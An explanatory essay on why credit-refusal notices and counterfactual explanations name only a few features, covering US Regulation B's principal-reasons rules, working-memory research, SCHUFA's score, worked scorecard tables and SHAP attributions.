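# Sparse explanations in algorithmic decisions: why principal reasons and counterfactual explanations select only a few features

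## What is a sparse explanation, and who receives one?

A lender that refuses a loan application usually gives the applicant a short reason. In the United States, the reason might be "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a phrase from the sample notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare that phrase with a kind of answer that comes from computer science: "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." The first answer tells applicants that their income counted against them, and the second also tells them how much more would have been enough. Both mention only income, although the lender may have used a computer model that took in hundreds of pieces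 of information about the applicant.

A sparse explanation accounts for one decision by naming only a few of the features the model used. A feature is a piece of information about a person that the model uses, such as income or months in the current job. US credit law calls it a "factor". The model is a rule, usually one that a computer has fitted to records of past cases, for turning a person's features into a score or a prediction. The decision subject is the person about whom the lender, employer or agency decides.

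The lender compares the score with a cutoff. It declines applicants who score below the cutoff if the model awards points for good signs, or above it if the model estimates the risk of default. For example, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a bank that declines anyone whose estimated odds of default exceed a cutoff.

Many explanations also compare the applicant with a reference point drawn from other applicants, such as the average of those approved. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an example, a refusal letter written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a record in the German Credit data, a standard research dataset. The applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, and the letter contrasts this with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It also gives the credit model's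 estimate of risk, 70 percent, and the pass mark, 25 percent. Although the letter runs to several paragraphs, it is still a sparse explanation, because it is built around the three features that a common scoring method ranked highest for this applicant and mentions only one other in passing.

What counts as one feature depends partly on how inputs are grouped. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use as a single block, because the share is the balance divided by the limit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that groups several measures of credit history under one reason. A notice with four reasons can therefore be based on many more than four inputs.

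### Feature-highlighting explanations

Barocas and colleagues call an explanation "feature-highlighting" if it points to specific features that mattered to an individual decision and withholds the others. They leave open what it means for a feature to "matter", since different methods define it differently. The term overlaps with "sparse explanation" but is not a synonym. An explanation that named thirty of a model's forty features would be feature-highlighting but not sparse.

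Two kinds of sparse explanation are principal reasons and counterfactual explanations. Principal reasons are the main grounds for a refusal, which US credit law requires the lender to state. Applicants find them in an adverse action notice, which a lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise.

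Much of the later work on counterfactuals draws on *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a lender refuses a loan to a person with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. In general, such an explanation gives the person's score and their values on certain features, then different values for those features and the score that would have followed if every other feature had stayed the same. It describes how the result depends on facts about the person, not how the model works inside, because Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that a person could use without understanding the model.

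Principal reasons and counterfactuals have separate origins. US lenders were stating reasons under consumer credit statutes of the 1970s, long before anyone framed an explanation as a search for the nearest case that a model would classify differently. Barocas and colleagues observe that law and computer science nevertheless settled on the same format, a small subset of features. They also argue that principal reasons serve to justify a decision and counterfactuals to guide future action, so an applicant who received both could not assume that they would agree.

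### Who receives one

Different people need explanations of a model, and a short list of features does not suit all of them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the people who build a system with the people subject to it. Builders want to know whether the system works as intended and complies with equality law. Decision subjects are more likely to ask whether it treats them fairly and how they could get a better result next time. A developer trying to find out why a model makes errors can work through a long list of features and run the model again, while an applicant usually has only a single letter to go on.

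In the United States, that letter goes mainly to people who have received an unfavorable decision. Besides those refused outright, Barocas and colleagues mention people who receive a subprime interest rate or lose a job opportunity because of their credit. The group is large. According to the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026), the overall rejection rate for credit over the previous twelve months was 16.1 percent in June 2026, down from 23.1 percent in June 2025. That figure covers all kinds of credit, and some of those refusals will have come from a loan officer's judgement, with no learned model involved.

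Some of these applicants don't see reasons straight away, because one of the CFPB's sample forms only offers to supply them if the applicant asks within 60 days. Other applicants may receive two short lists. The CFPB's main sample notice has a section for the lender's principal reasons and, where the lender also used a credit score from an outside bureau, a separate space for the "key factors" that lowered the score. An applicant could reasonably find this confusing, since the lender's decision and the bureau's score can come from different models, and the notice warns that the bureau cannot explain the lender's decision.

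Approved applicants do not get an adverse action notice. Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactuals for favourable automated decisions as well as unfavourable ones. An approved borrower could learn, for example, how much lower their income would have had to be for the lender to refuse the loan.

### What a lender could disclose

A lender could disclose four things about a scored decision: the names of the features, the person's values for them, the model's weights for them, and the whole model. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, provides an example of all four. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that it calls completely transparent. The old score used about 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. The new one uses twelve, each worth a certain number of points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999.

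One of the twelve criteria counts the inquiries that banks made over the past year because a person applied for a current account or a credit card, together with any accounts or cards that the person then opened. Someone who knows only the name of this feature can guess at its effect but cannot check it. They also need the person's value, which may not be obvious because SCHUFA counts several requests within 28 days as one. Somebody who applied for three cards in a fortnight therefore has a value of one. The weights are in the points table, which gives 117 points for no inquiries, 82 for one, 44 for two and none for three or more. The whole model consists of the tables for all twelve criteria and the instruction to add up the points, so anyone with those tables and their own values can recalculate their score.

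Weights are much less informative in other types of model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three features: race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. A student who received every weight would still have almost no idea how the network had predicted their grade.

Principal reasons disclose very little when measured against these four possibilities. They consist of the names of a few features, sometimes with an indication of direction, as in "insufficient". The direction is optional, since the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Its sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring includes a statement that the applicant did not score enough points and a list of four reasons, including type of occupation and number of recent inquiries. The letter has no space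 for the points on each feature or for the pass mark. The applicant can find out some of the underlying values from their credit report, because the notice also includes instructions for getting a free copy and disputing mistakes in it.

A counterfactual explanation discloses a feature's name, the person's value for it, and another value that would have changed the result. It contains no weights, but it reveals one fact about how the model behaves. Barocas and colleagues point out that an outsider with enough such facts could reconstruct the model, so explaining a decision and disclosing the model differ in degree.

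Disclosing a whole scoring model does not fully explain a decision that uses the score. SCHUFA's tables explain its score, but a bank combines that score with other data and makes its own decision. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, includes among its questions for legislators how people can find out how their score affects their chances of getting a loan or a phone contract. The question affects many people, since SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million.

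The same report collects complaints that local advice centres received between March and May 2026. One person wrote that consumers could not tell which features had caused a downgrade or how to improve the score. A sparse explanation is supposed to answer this question, but publishing the criteria had not answered it for this person. The complaints are weak evidence about transparency in general, because vzbv selected striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such problems are. Many of the people were also comparing a new score with an old one that SCHUFA had calculated differently.

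### A scorecard with six features

The differences between methods of explanation are easiest to see on a small model. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on six features and approves anyone with at least 200 points. Lenders have long built scorecards like this. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the usual method. The lender divides each feature into categories and gives each category a value based on how common it is among borrowers who defaulted, relative to those who did not. The lender then multiplies that value by a coefficient fitted to past loans to get the feature's contribution to the score.

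The table shows the points of one invented applicant, along with two sets of averages and the most points that each feature can earn.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average of applicants just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 20 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Card balances | 30 | 40 | 55 | 75 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 25 | 40 |
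| Income | 45 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Time in job | 20 | 25 | 28 | 40 |
| Recent applications | 35 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | **160** | **205** | **220** | **320** |

The applicant has 160 points, 40 short of the pass mark, so the lender refuses the loan. Each entry shows the points awarded for a feature rather than the applicant's actual value. The 45 for income, for example, is what the scorecard awards for a salary in a certain range. More points are always better, so a high figure for recent applications means the applicant has made few of them.

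The two columns of averages are two possible reference points. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official interpretations of the US rules describe both comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and comparisons with all applicants. The average for all applicants, 220, is higher than the average for those who just passed because many applicants in this invented population score well above the pass mark.

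The scorecard is simpler than many models now in use because the points for each feature do not depend on the other features. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, a borrower using 85 percent of their available credit gets the same value for it in a conventional scorecard whether they have a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. Gradient-boosted trees, a type of model that adds together many small decision trees, can count that 85 percent differently for the two borrowers. With such a model, the lender could still calculate the applicant's total, but would have to choose a rule for dividing it among the features before filling in the six entries above.

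## Why not list every feature the model used?

The lender with the six-feature scorecard could print all six features in its refusal letter, with the applicant's points beside each one. If its model used 250 features, the list would run to several pages, but the lender could still post it online at almost no cost. The reasons for a short list are therefore that a long one is harder for the applicant to read and understand, and that the lender may not want applicants or competitors to know how its model works.

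Discussions often mix reasons that benefit the applicant with reasons that benefit the firm. Barocas and colleagues give five reasons why feature-highlighting explanations are popular. Only one mainly benefits the applicant, who is promised a concrete justification or precise instructions for getting a different result. The other four benefit the firm, which can use a model of any complexity, keep the model secret and harder to game, produce explanations automatically, and appear to satisfy the law in the United States and Europe. The firm could get all four benefits even if applicants would be better off with a longer list.

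### Would a full list overwhelm the reader?

Barocas and colleagues write that learned models can consider a very large number of features, and that an explanation that suggested changing every one "would be overwhelming". They cite no experiment for this, though it is hard to disagree with. It is a good reason to limit recommendations, but a weaker reason to limit an account of what the model used, because reading the names of forty features is less work than following forty instructions, and many of the features will need no action. The applicant in the scorecard example already earns more points for income and for recent applications than the average applicant just above the pass mark. A complete list could show this, leaving the applicant four features to think about.

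Wachter and colleagues instead point to the limits of human working memory, which keeps information in mind for immediate use. It can hold about seven items, while modern neural networks can have more than ten million parameters, the adjustable numbers that control their behaviour. Wachter and colleagues therefore question whether any information about the logic of such a network could be meaningful to a human reader.

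This argument counts against describing a model's internal workings, but not against listing its features. Their network for predicting law students' grades has 941 weights but only three features, which fit on one line. The limit might matter more for a model with hundreds of features, depending on what the memory experiments measured.

### What the memory experiments measured

The figure of seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), in which the Harvard psychologist George Miller brought together several kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a single tone and tried to identify it by number. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often made mistakes with five or more. In another, people heard a list read aloud at one item per second and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine zeros and ones, or about five one-syllable words.

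Miller warned against treating these as a single limit. The ability to identify tones depends on the amount of information in them, while memory for a list depends on the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each carries. Miller suspected that seven appeared in both cases by coincidence.

An "item" is also hard to define, because people can group several small items into a larger unit, which Miller called a chunk, and remember that instead. The researcher Sidney Smith practised translating strings of zeros and ones into larger units until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. The same must apply to features. A mortgage broker may see a credit card's balance, its limit and the share in use as one fact about the applicant's borrowing, while a first-time applicant sees three separate facts.

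Later researchers have mostly argued for a smaller number than seven. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) describes seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the limit at about four chunks when the experiment prevents people from rehearsing or grouping the material. The dispute has continued, and Morra, Patella and Muscella's *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) cites averages from about three to about eight, depending on the task and how researchers analyse it.

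The limit of four in these experiments may not explain the four reasons in the CFPB's sample letter. In the experiments, the material disappears before people respond, whereas an applicant can reread the letter, underline parts of it or show it to somebody else. Even a few extra seconds of viewing can make a difference. In one of the tasks that Morra and colleagues used, people looked at an array of coloured squares and then judged whether one had changed colour. Estimated capacity was higher when the squares stayed in view for five seconds than for about an eighth of a second, probably because people had time to group them.

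Memory matters once the reader puts the letter away. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word chosen at random. Errors rose with the length of the list, mostly because people gave a different word from the same list. They very rarely gave a word that had not been on it. If lists of features work in the same way, an applicant who had read a list of thirty features might later remember that the letter mentioned both a card balance and a recent inquiry, but have to reread it to find out which one lowered the score more.

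### Attention and dilution

Limited attention is a better argument for a short list, because it applies even while the reader is looking at the list. In one experiment that George Miller reviewed, Irwin Pollack and Ficks played tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, with five possible values for each, and listeners rated every tone on all six. They could tell apart about 150 categories of tone, far more than the six or so they could distinguish by pitch alone, but Miller interpreted such results to mean that people judge any one attribute less accurately as others are added. In an older experiment he also reviewed, observers who knew in advance which of three attributes they would have to report did better than observers who found out afterwards.

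A short list, like the advance instruction, directs attention to a few features. But the tones experiment also supports longer lists, because listeners took in more information overall when they judged six things roughly than when they judged one thing well. An applicant planning what to do before applying again may need precise information about two features, while one looking for a mistake in the lender's records would do better with a rough look at all of them. These experiments tested perception, though, and a person reading a letter at home has much more time than a listener identifying a tone.

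Listing weak reasons beside strong ones can also make the strong ones less persuasive or less noticeable. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, treats this dilution as an issue for the design of AI explanations. On the scorecard, the applicant scores 30 points lower on payment history and 5 points lower on time in job than applicants just above the pass mark. A list that gave only the feature names would make the two look equally important, which could dilute the stronger reason.

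Leaving out time in job would solve this, but so would printing the points or putting the largest shortfall first. Dilution is therefore mainly an argument against unranked lists. It justifies leaving features out only when so many entries are trivial that readers give up before they understand the top ones.

### Do people want short explanations?

The way people explain things to each other also supports short lists. Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. They also tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" usually means "why was I refused when other people were approved?" Features on which the applicant matches or outdoes those people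 do not answer that question, so they can be left out as irrelevant, even if the reader could cope with a longer list.

The comparison with everyday explanation has weaknesses, though. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI*, a feature's relevance depends on the listener's interests and expectations as well as its statistical weight, and an explanation has to go beyond what the listener already believes. A friend can judge what the listener cares about and already believes, and can answer follow-up questions. A lender that sends automated letters does not know which applicants are already aware of a missed payment.

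*Explainable AI* (2017) adds that listeners can usually fill in the rest from one or two causes. That works when they know the background. Somebody who hears that a friend was late because of snow can imagine the slow traffic, but an applicant who reads "length of credit history" has no similar way to work out what else a lender's model used. The paper accepts that selection may have little value for simple models, and that a visual display might show many causes at once. It recommends selection when there are more than a handful of causes.

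Experiments have given mixed results on whether people prefer simpler explanations. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* summarises a well-known one, in which people read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which covered all three symptoms, to a set that gave each symptom its own cause (she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus). Later laboratory studies also found a preference for simple explanations, but studies in more natural settings found that complexity makes explanations more satisfying.

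The pregnancy example supports sparse explanations less than it might seem to. "She is pregnant" is short but explains all the symptoms, whereas a list of four features from a model with 250 is short because it omits the other 246. People who like the first kind of short explanation may not accept the second.

Other studies suggest that people want more detail when they think the event calls for it. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) had participants read about events and then predict how complex a satisfying explanation would be, write one themselves, or rate explanations written by others. Across four studies, people preferred explanations whose complexity matched that of the event. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, participants preferred a set of causes that together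 were enough to produce an effect over the single factor that differed between two cases. An applicant who regards a credit decision as complicated might therefore find "income insufficient" unsatisfying, even if it is accurate. However, these studies measured which explanations people prefer, and people may still make better use of a short list than of the longer one they would have chosen.

### What does the firm want to protect?

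A lender may have spent years collecting the data behind its model, and a competitor with a copy could avoid that work. Wachter and colleagues note that firms have an interest in not sharing details of their algorithms because doing so could reveal trade secrets, compromise other people's privacy, or help applicants manipulate the system.

Listing every feature by name would show competitors what data the lender collects or buys, which could matter if the lender had found an unusual source. The weights would be far more useful to them. Privacy is a weak objection to either disclosure, because a list of the features used for one applicant, with that applicant's values, contains nothing about anyone else. Not every firm needs secrecy. SCHUFA publishes its full points tables, although such a dominant bureau may have less to fear from imitators than a small lender.

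Gaming means changing a feature's value without changing what the lender hoped to measure. Suppose a model awards points for low card balances. The lender would be happy if applicants who learned this paid off their debts. But an applicant might instead move the debt to a relative's card, which lowers the balance without making the applicant more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues regard gaming as one instance of a general problem, which is that people can often change a feature in ways the lender did not have in mind.

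Gaming can hurt other borrowers too. If a feature stops distinguishing good risks from bad ones, the lender may charge everybody more. But short lists may not do much to prevent gaming. They direct applicants to the features that hurt their applications most, and a counterfactual also includes a value to aim for. The danger also varies by feature, since ten years of regular payments are much harder to fake than a low balance on one day.

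### How can someone rebuild a model from its answers?

A firm that keeps its model secret may still reveal it through the answers it gives. Barocas and colleagues note this risk and cite a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and others on stealing machine learning models through prediction APIs, which let outside users send data to a model and receive its predictions.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. Each exact score gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen scores are enough to find them all. Here is an invented model with two features and three scores.

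| Income (thousands) | Years in job | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 2 | 90 |
| 31 | 2 | 92 |
| 30 | 3 | 95 |

Only income changes between the first row and the second. It rises by one unit and the score rises by 2, so the weight for income is 2. The third row differs from the first by one year in the job and 5 points, so the weight for years in the job is 5. In the first row, income contributes 60 points and years in the job contribute 10, which leaves a constant of 20. An outsider can now calculate any applicant's score. With 250 features, the same method would take 251 scores.

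The points have to be well chosen because some scores repeat the same information. If income and years in the job had risen together by one unit each time, the three scores would have been 90, 97 and 104. The outsider would learn that the two weights add up to 7, but not what each weight is. In general, the changes from the starting point must be linearly independent, meaning that no change is a combination of the others.

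The method also works for logistic regression, a common credit model that produces a probability. The outsider first converts each probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is a linear function of the features. If the scores are rounded, the result is approximate. Models with nonlinear effects or interactions between features usually require many more answers.

A list of principal reasons reveals very little of this kind because it contains no scores, but counterfactuals reveal more. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the model is linear and both figures are the smallest that would work, $5,000 and six months must be worth the same number of points, so $2,500 and three months together would also be just enough.

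Suppose that changing any one feature enough could have reversed the lender's decision. If a single letter told a rejected applicant how much each of the d features would have had to change by itself, the applicant could use those d numbers to predict the lender's decision about anybody. For each feature, the applicant would divide the difference between the new person and themselves by the change that would have been enough, then add up the results. The lender approves the new person if the total is at least one.

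Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) write in *NICE*, a paper on an algorithm for finding counterfactuals, that such explanations disclose no trade secrets or private data. That claim is reasonable for one counterfactual sent to one person, but less safe when a lender offers each applicant several or when many applicants compare their letters. The privacy claim also needs some care for their own algorithm, which builds a counterfactual by copying values from a similar person in the training data, though without that person's name.

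Most applicants would struggle to carry out this kind of reconstruction because they cannot set their features at will, and few would apply hundreds of times. Barocas and colleagues see more danger in remedies meant to help applicants, such as varied sets of counterfactuals and interactive tools that let people explore the effect of a change. Their examples of such tools include Credit Karma's credit score simulator. If such a tool returned exact scores from the lender's real model, a user could collect the d + 1 answers in an afternoon.

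### Which reasons are for the reader's sake?

The lender could put three or four features on the first page of its letter and offer the full list to anyone who asked. The first page would suit the reader's limited attention, keep important features separate from trivial ones, and resemble the selective explanations people give each other. None of these benefits is a reason to refuse the full list to an applicant who wants it. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who sees the complete model, finds it overwhelming and would prefer a counterfactual, but that applicant has at least had the chance to compare the two.

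Refusing an applicant's request for the full list of features serves only the lender's interests, apart from any protection other borrowers get from a model that is harder to game. The lender's reasons are also stronger for some information than for others. The risk that someone could reconstruct the model is a serious argument against giving out unlimited exact scores, or a separate counterfactual for every feature. It is a weak argument against telling an applicant the names of all the features and the values the lender holds for them, because without scores or weights these don't show how the model combines them. To justify withholding even the names, a lender has to argue that its data sources should stay secret or that applicants could game the model, and the strength of both arguments depends on the feature.

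## What does US credit law require, and how are the reasons chosen?

A US lender must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for its decision, but it doesn't have to disclose most of its model's features. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it re-enacted the law with more protected characteristics, including race, religion, national origin and age, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that amends the regulations under the act.

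The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, quoted at the start of *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives two purposes for requiring reasons. One was to deter discrimination, which the senators expected to fall if lenders had to explain their decisions. The other was to educate applicants, who would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example because they had recently moved to the area, had just changed jobs or had already borrowed too much.

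The Federal Reserve Board gave a further purpose for the notices in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), a revision of the regulations it was then responsible for. It wrote that notices enable some recipients to find and correct errors in their credit reports.

These purposes favour lists of different lengths, because applicants need a longer list to find errors than to improve their credit records. Discrimination is hard to spot in a single letter of any length, because the applicant does not know whether the lender approved others with the same weaknesses. Deterrence may depend less on what the applicant reads than on the lender having to write down a reason it could later defend.

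### What must the notice contain?

The details are in Regulation B, which the CFPB took over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011 and republished with only technical changes. Under paragraph (b)(2) of the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. It may mention the score, as the CFPB's sample letter for credit scoring does, but it must also give the reasons.

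The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its notices orally.

Regulation B comes with an official commentary, which contains most of the guidance on how to draw up the list. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* includes these rules:

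- The regulation sets no number of reasons, but disclosing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- If the lender used a credit scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

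A lender has to disclose an actual reason even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

The third rule lets a lender write only "length of residence", which is hard to reconcile with the educational purpose. According to the Senate report, applicants would learn that their residence in the area was too short. Few people would suspect that they had lived somewhere too long, but the direction is harder to guess for a feature such as the number of credit cards, where having too many or too few could lower a score.

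The advice about four reasons can also conflict with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. If an applicant falls ten points short on each of five features, a lender that names only four omits one that mattered as much as the others. Naming all five would be safer, and the regulation allows it. In a model with 250 features, each might lower the score so little that none seems "principal" in the ordinary sense. The lender must still give some reasons, and the commentary sets no threshold for deciding which features qualify.

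Some refusals have a shorter explanation. For instance, a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must disclose the bankruptcy. If a lender uses both a scoring system and a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but is refused by the officer should get reasons from the officer's review. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer refuses the loan after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both stages, and the commentary's advice about four reasons applies to the combined total.

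### Where does the number four come from?

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), sets a firmer limit. When a lender uses a credit score in taking adverse action, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of inquiries on the person's credit report is one of them.

These are the "key factors" that have their own space on the CFPB's sample notice, and the CFPB says they cannot replace the principal reasons. A lender that refuses an applicant because of overdue debts on a credit report must give those debts as the reason, and disclosing that it obtained a report is not enough. An applicant could therefore receive four principal reasons and five key factors in the same notice, though some would probably overlap.

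The commentary cites no evidence for its claim that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The FCRA's use of the same number is weak support, because one limit may have been copied from the other. The FCRA also allows a fifth item when it concerns inquiries, which suggests that its limit does not reflect how much people can take in, since a fifth item would be too much for readers whatever its subject. The exception makes more sense as a way to keep inquiries from displacing another factor.

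### Two official methods on the scorecard

The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system and accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results. In both, the lender finds the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

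The next table applies both methods to the applicant from the six-feature scorecard, who scored 160 points when the pass mark was 200. A negative number means the applicant did better than the average. The last column shows a third possible method, which measures how far the applicant falls below the maximum points for each feature.

| Feature | Points below applicants just above the pass mark | Points below all applicants | Points below the maximum |
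|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Card balances | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Income | −5 | −3 | 15 |
| Time in job | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Recent applications | −15 | −5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **45** | **60** | **160** |

If the lender gives two reasons, the official methods produce different letters. When the applicant is compared with applicants just above the pass mark, the largest gaps are in payment history (30) and length of credit history (20). When the comparison is with all applicants, the largest gaps are in card balances (25) and payment history (20). The applicant, the model and the decision are the same in both cases, and both letters would comply with the regulation.

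The lists differ because the applicants who barely passed also had relatively high card debts, which they made up for with good payment records. They averaged only 40 points for balances, against 55 for all applicants, so the applicant's 30 is closer to their average.

With four reasons, both methods select payment history, card balances, length of credit history and time in job, though in a different order. They agree because the scorecard has only six features and the applicant does better than average on two of them, which leaves four to choose from. In a model with 250 features, there would be many more candidates for the last places, so the two methods could select different ones.

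A change in the pass mark can also change the reasons under the first method. If the lender raised it from 200 to 230, it would compare the applicant with a different group, whose card balances might be lower. The same applicant, still with 160 points, could then get a different list of reasons. The second method's averages don't depend on the pass mark, but they change when different kinds of people apply. The commentary allows lenders to calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it, so a lender could compare this year's applicants with people who applied several years ago.

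### Points below the maximum

The third method needs no data on other applicants, because the scorecard lists the maximum for each feature. It produces the same four features for this applicant as the official methods, in the same order as the comparison with all applicants.

Measuring from the maximum has the weakness that it combines the applicant's gap from the average with the average's gap from the maximum. For card balances, the applicant falls 45 points short of the maximum, of which 25 are below the average and 20 are points the average applicant also misses. Features on which hardly anyone gets full points will therefore appear in many letters, whether or not the applicant is unusual.

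Suppose the applicant in the example had 42 points for income and 25 for time in job, instead of 45 and 20. Income would be at the average for all applicants, and time in job would be three points below its average. The maximum method would still choose income as the fourth reason, because income is 18 points below its maximum and time in job is only 15 below. The letter would therefore give income as a reason for refusing an applicant with an average income score.

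It is unclear whether this counts as "substantially similar", because the commentary does not specify how similar the results must be, or whether a lender should compare the methods applicant by applicant or across all applicants. A cautious lender could run both methods on past applications and count how often the lists differ.

### What does SHAP add?

Both official methods assume that each feature has its own points, which is not true of models such as gradient-boosted trees. To give reasons for these models' decisions, a lender needs a way to divide the score among the features. A widely used method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation among the participants.

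SHAP starts with the average score of a reference group. It then substitutes the applicant's values one feature at a time and records how much the average score changes at each step. A feature's change can depend on which features were substituted earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order, of which there are 720 for six features.

Stated exactly, let v(S) be the average score when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the other features have values taken from members of the reference group. If the model has d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

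φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features without i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average score from adding i to S.

On the scorecard, each feature changes the score by the same amount, whatever order the lender puts them in. Starting from the average of 220 for all applicants, putting in payment history first lowers the score by 20 points, to 200. If the lender puts in card balances first, the score falls to 195, and payment history then lowers it by the same 20 points, to 175.

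The same is true of any additive model, which adds up separate points for each feature. Adding feature i replaces the reference group's average points for that feature with the applicant's points, whatever S already contains. The second bracket therefore always equals the applicant's points minus the average. The proportions in the first bracket add up to one, so the SHAP value equals this difference too. For payment history, the SHAP value is 20 − 40 = −20, the gap in the table with the sign reversed. The six SHAP values add up to −60, the difference between the applicant's 160 points and the average of 220.

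Applying SHAP to this scorecard would therefore give the same list as the commentary's first method if the reference group was applicants just above the pass mark, and the same list as the second if it was all applicants. The lender still has to choose the reference group, and the choice may be less visible with SHAP because it is a software setting.

Logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities, so the SHAP values for an applicant's probability of default may not match the gaps from the average.

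### What changes when features interact?

Suppose a different model starts at 230 points. It subtracts 40 if the applicant has both high card balances and a recent missed payment, but nothing for either alone. It also subtracts 25 if the applicant has been in their current job for less than a year. An applicant with all three problems scores 165. For simplicity, assume that nobody in the reference group has any of these problems.

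Whichever of high balances and the missed payment is added first leaves the score unchanged, and adding the other then lowers it by 40 points. SHAP averages the two orders, giving each factor −20. Time in job gets −25 in every order, so it comes first on the list.

The result is a defensible way to divide the 65 lost points, but it could mislead the applicant. Time in the job is at the top of the list, yet a longer time would have added only 25 points, while removing either the high balances or the missed payment alone would have added 40.

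The reference group also affects how SHAP divides the points lost to an interaction. If everyone in the group had high balances but no missed payments, the missed payment would lower the score by 40 points in every order, and the balances would have no effect. Balances would then disappear from the list, and the missed payment would rank above time in job.

For such models, it is difficult to say what it would mean for SHAP to give results "substantially similar" to those of the official methods. The official methods compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average, and this model has no separate points for balances or for missed payments. A lender can reasonably argue that SHAP is the natural extension of the official methods, because the two agree wherever both can be calculated. But this does not show that SHAP is the only extension, because other ways of dividing the 40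 points would also agree with the official methods on an additive scorecard.

### What changes when features correlate?

Correlation between features creates a separate problem, because SHAP has to fill in values for the features it has not yet added. One version of the method takes those values from the reference group without regard to the applicant's other features. The model may then have to score impossible applicants, such as somebody with a £5,000 card balance, a £2,000 limit and 10 percent of the limit in use. The model was not trained on such cases, so its scores for them may mean very little.

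Another version uses only values that are plausible given the features already in place. This avoids impossible combinations of values, but it can attribute part of a low score to a feature the model does not use. Suppose a model awards two points for each thousand of income and ignores time in job, and the two features always rise and fall together in the reference group. The applicant earns 30,000 and the average is 40,000, so the score is 20 points below average. Putting in the applicant's short time in job first lowers the expected income, so time in job gets the full −20. Income gets the full −20 if it goes in first, so each feature gets −10 when averaged over the two orders.

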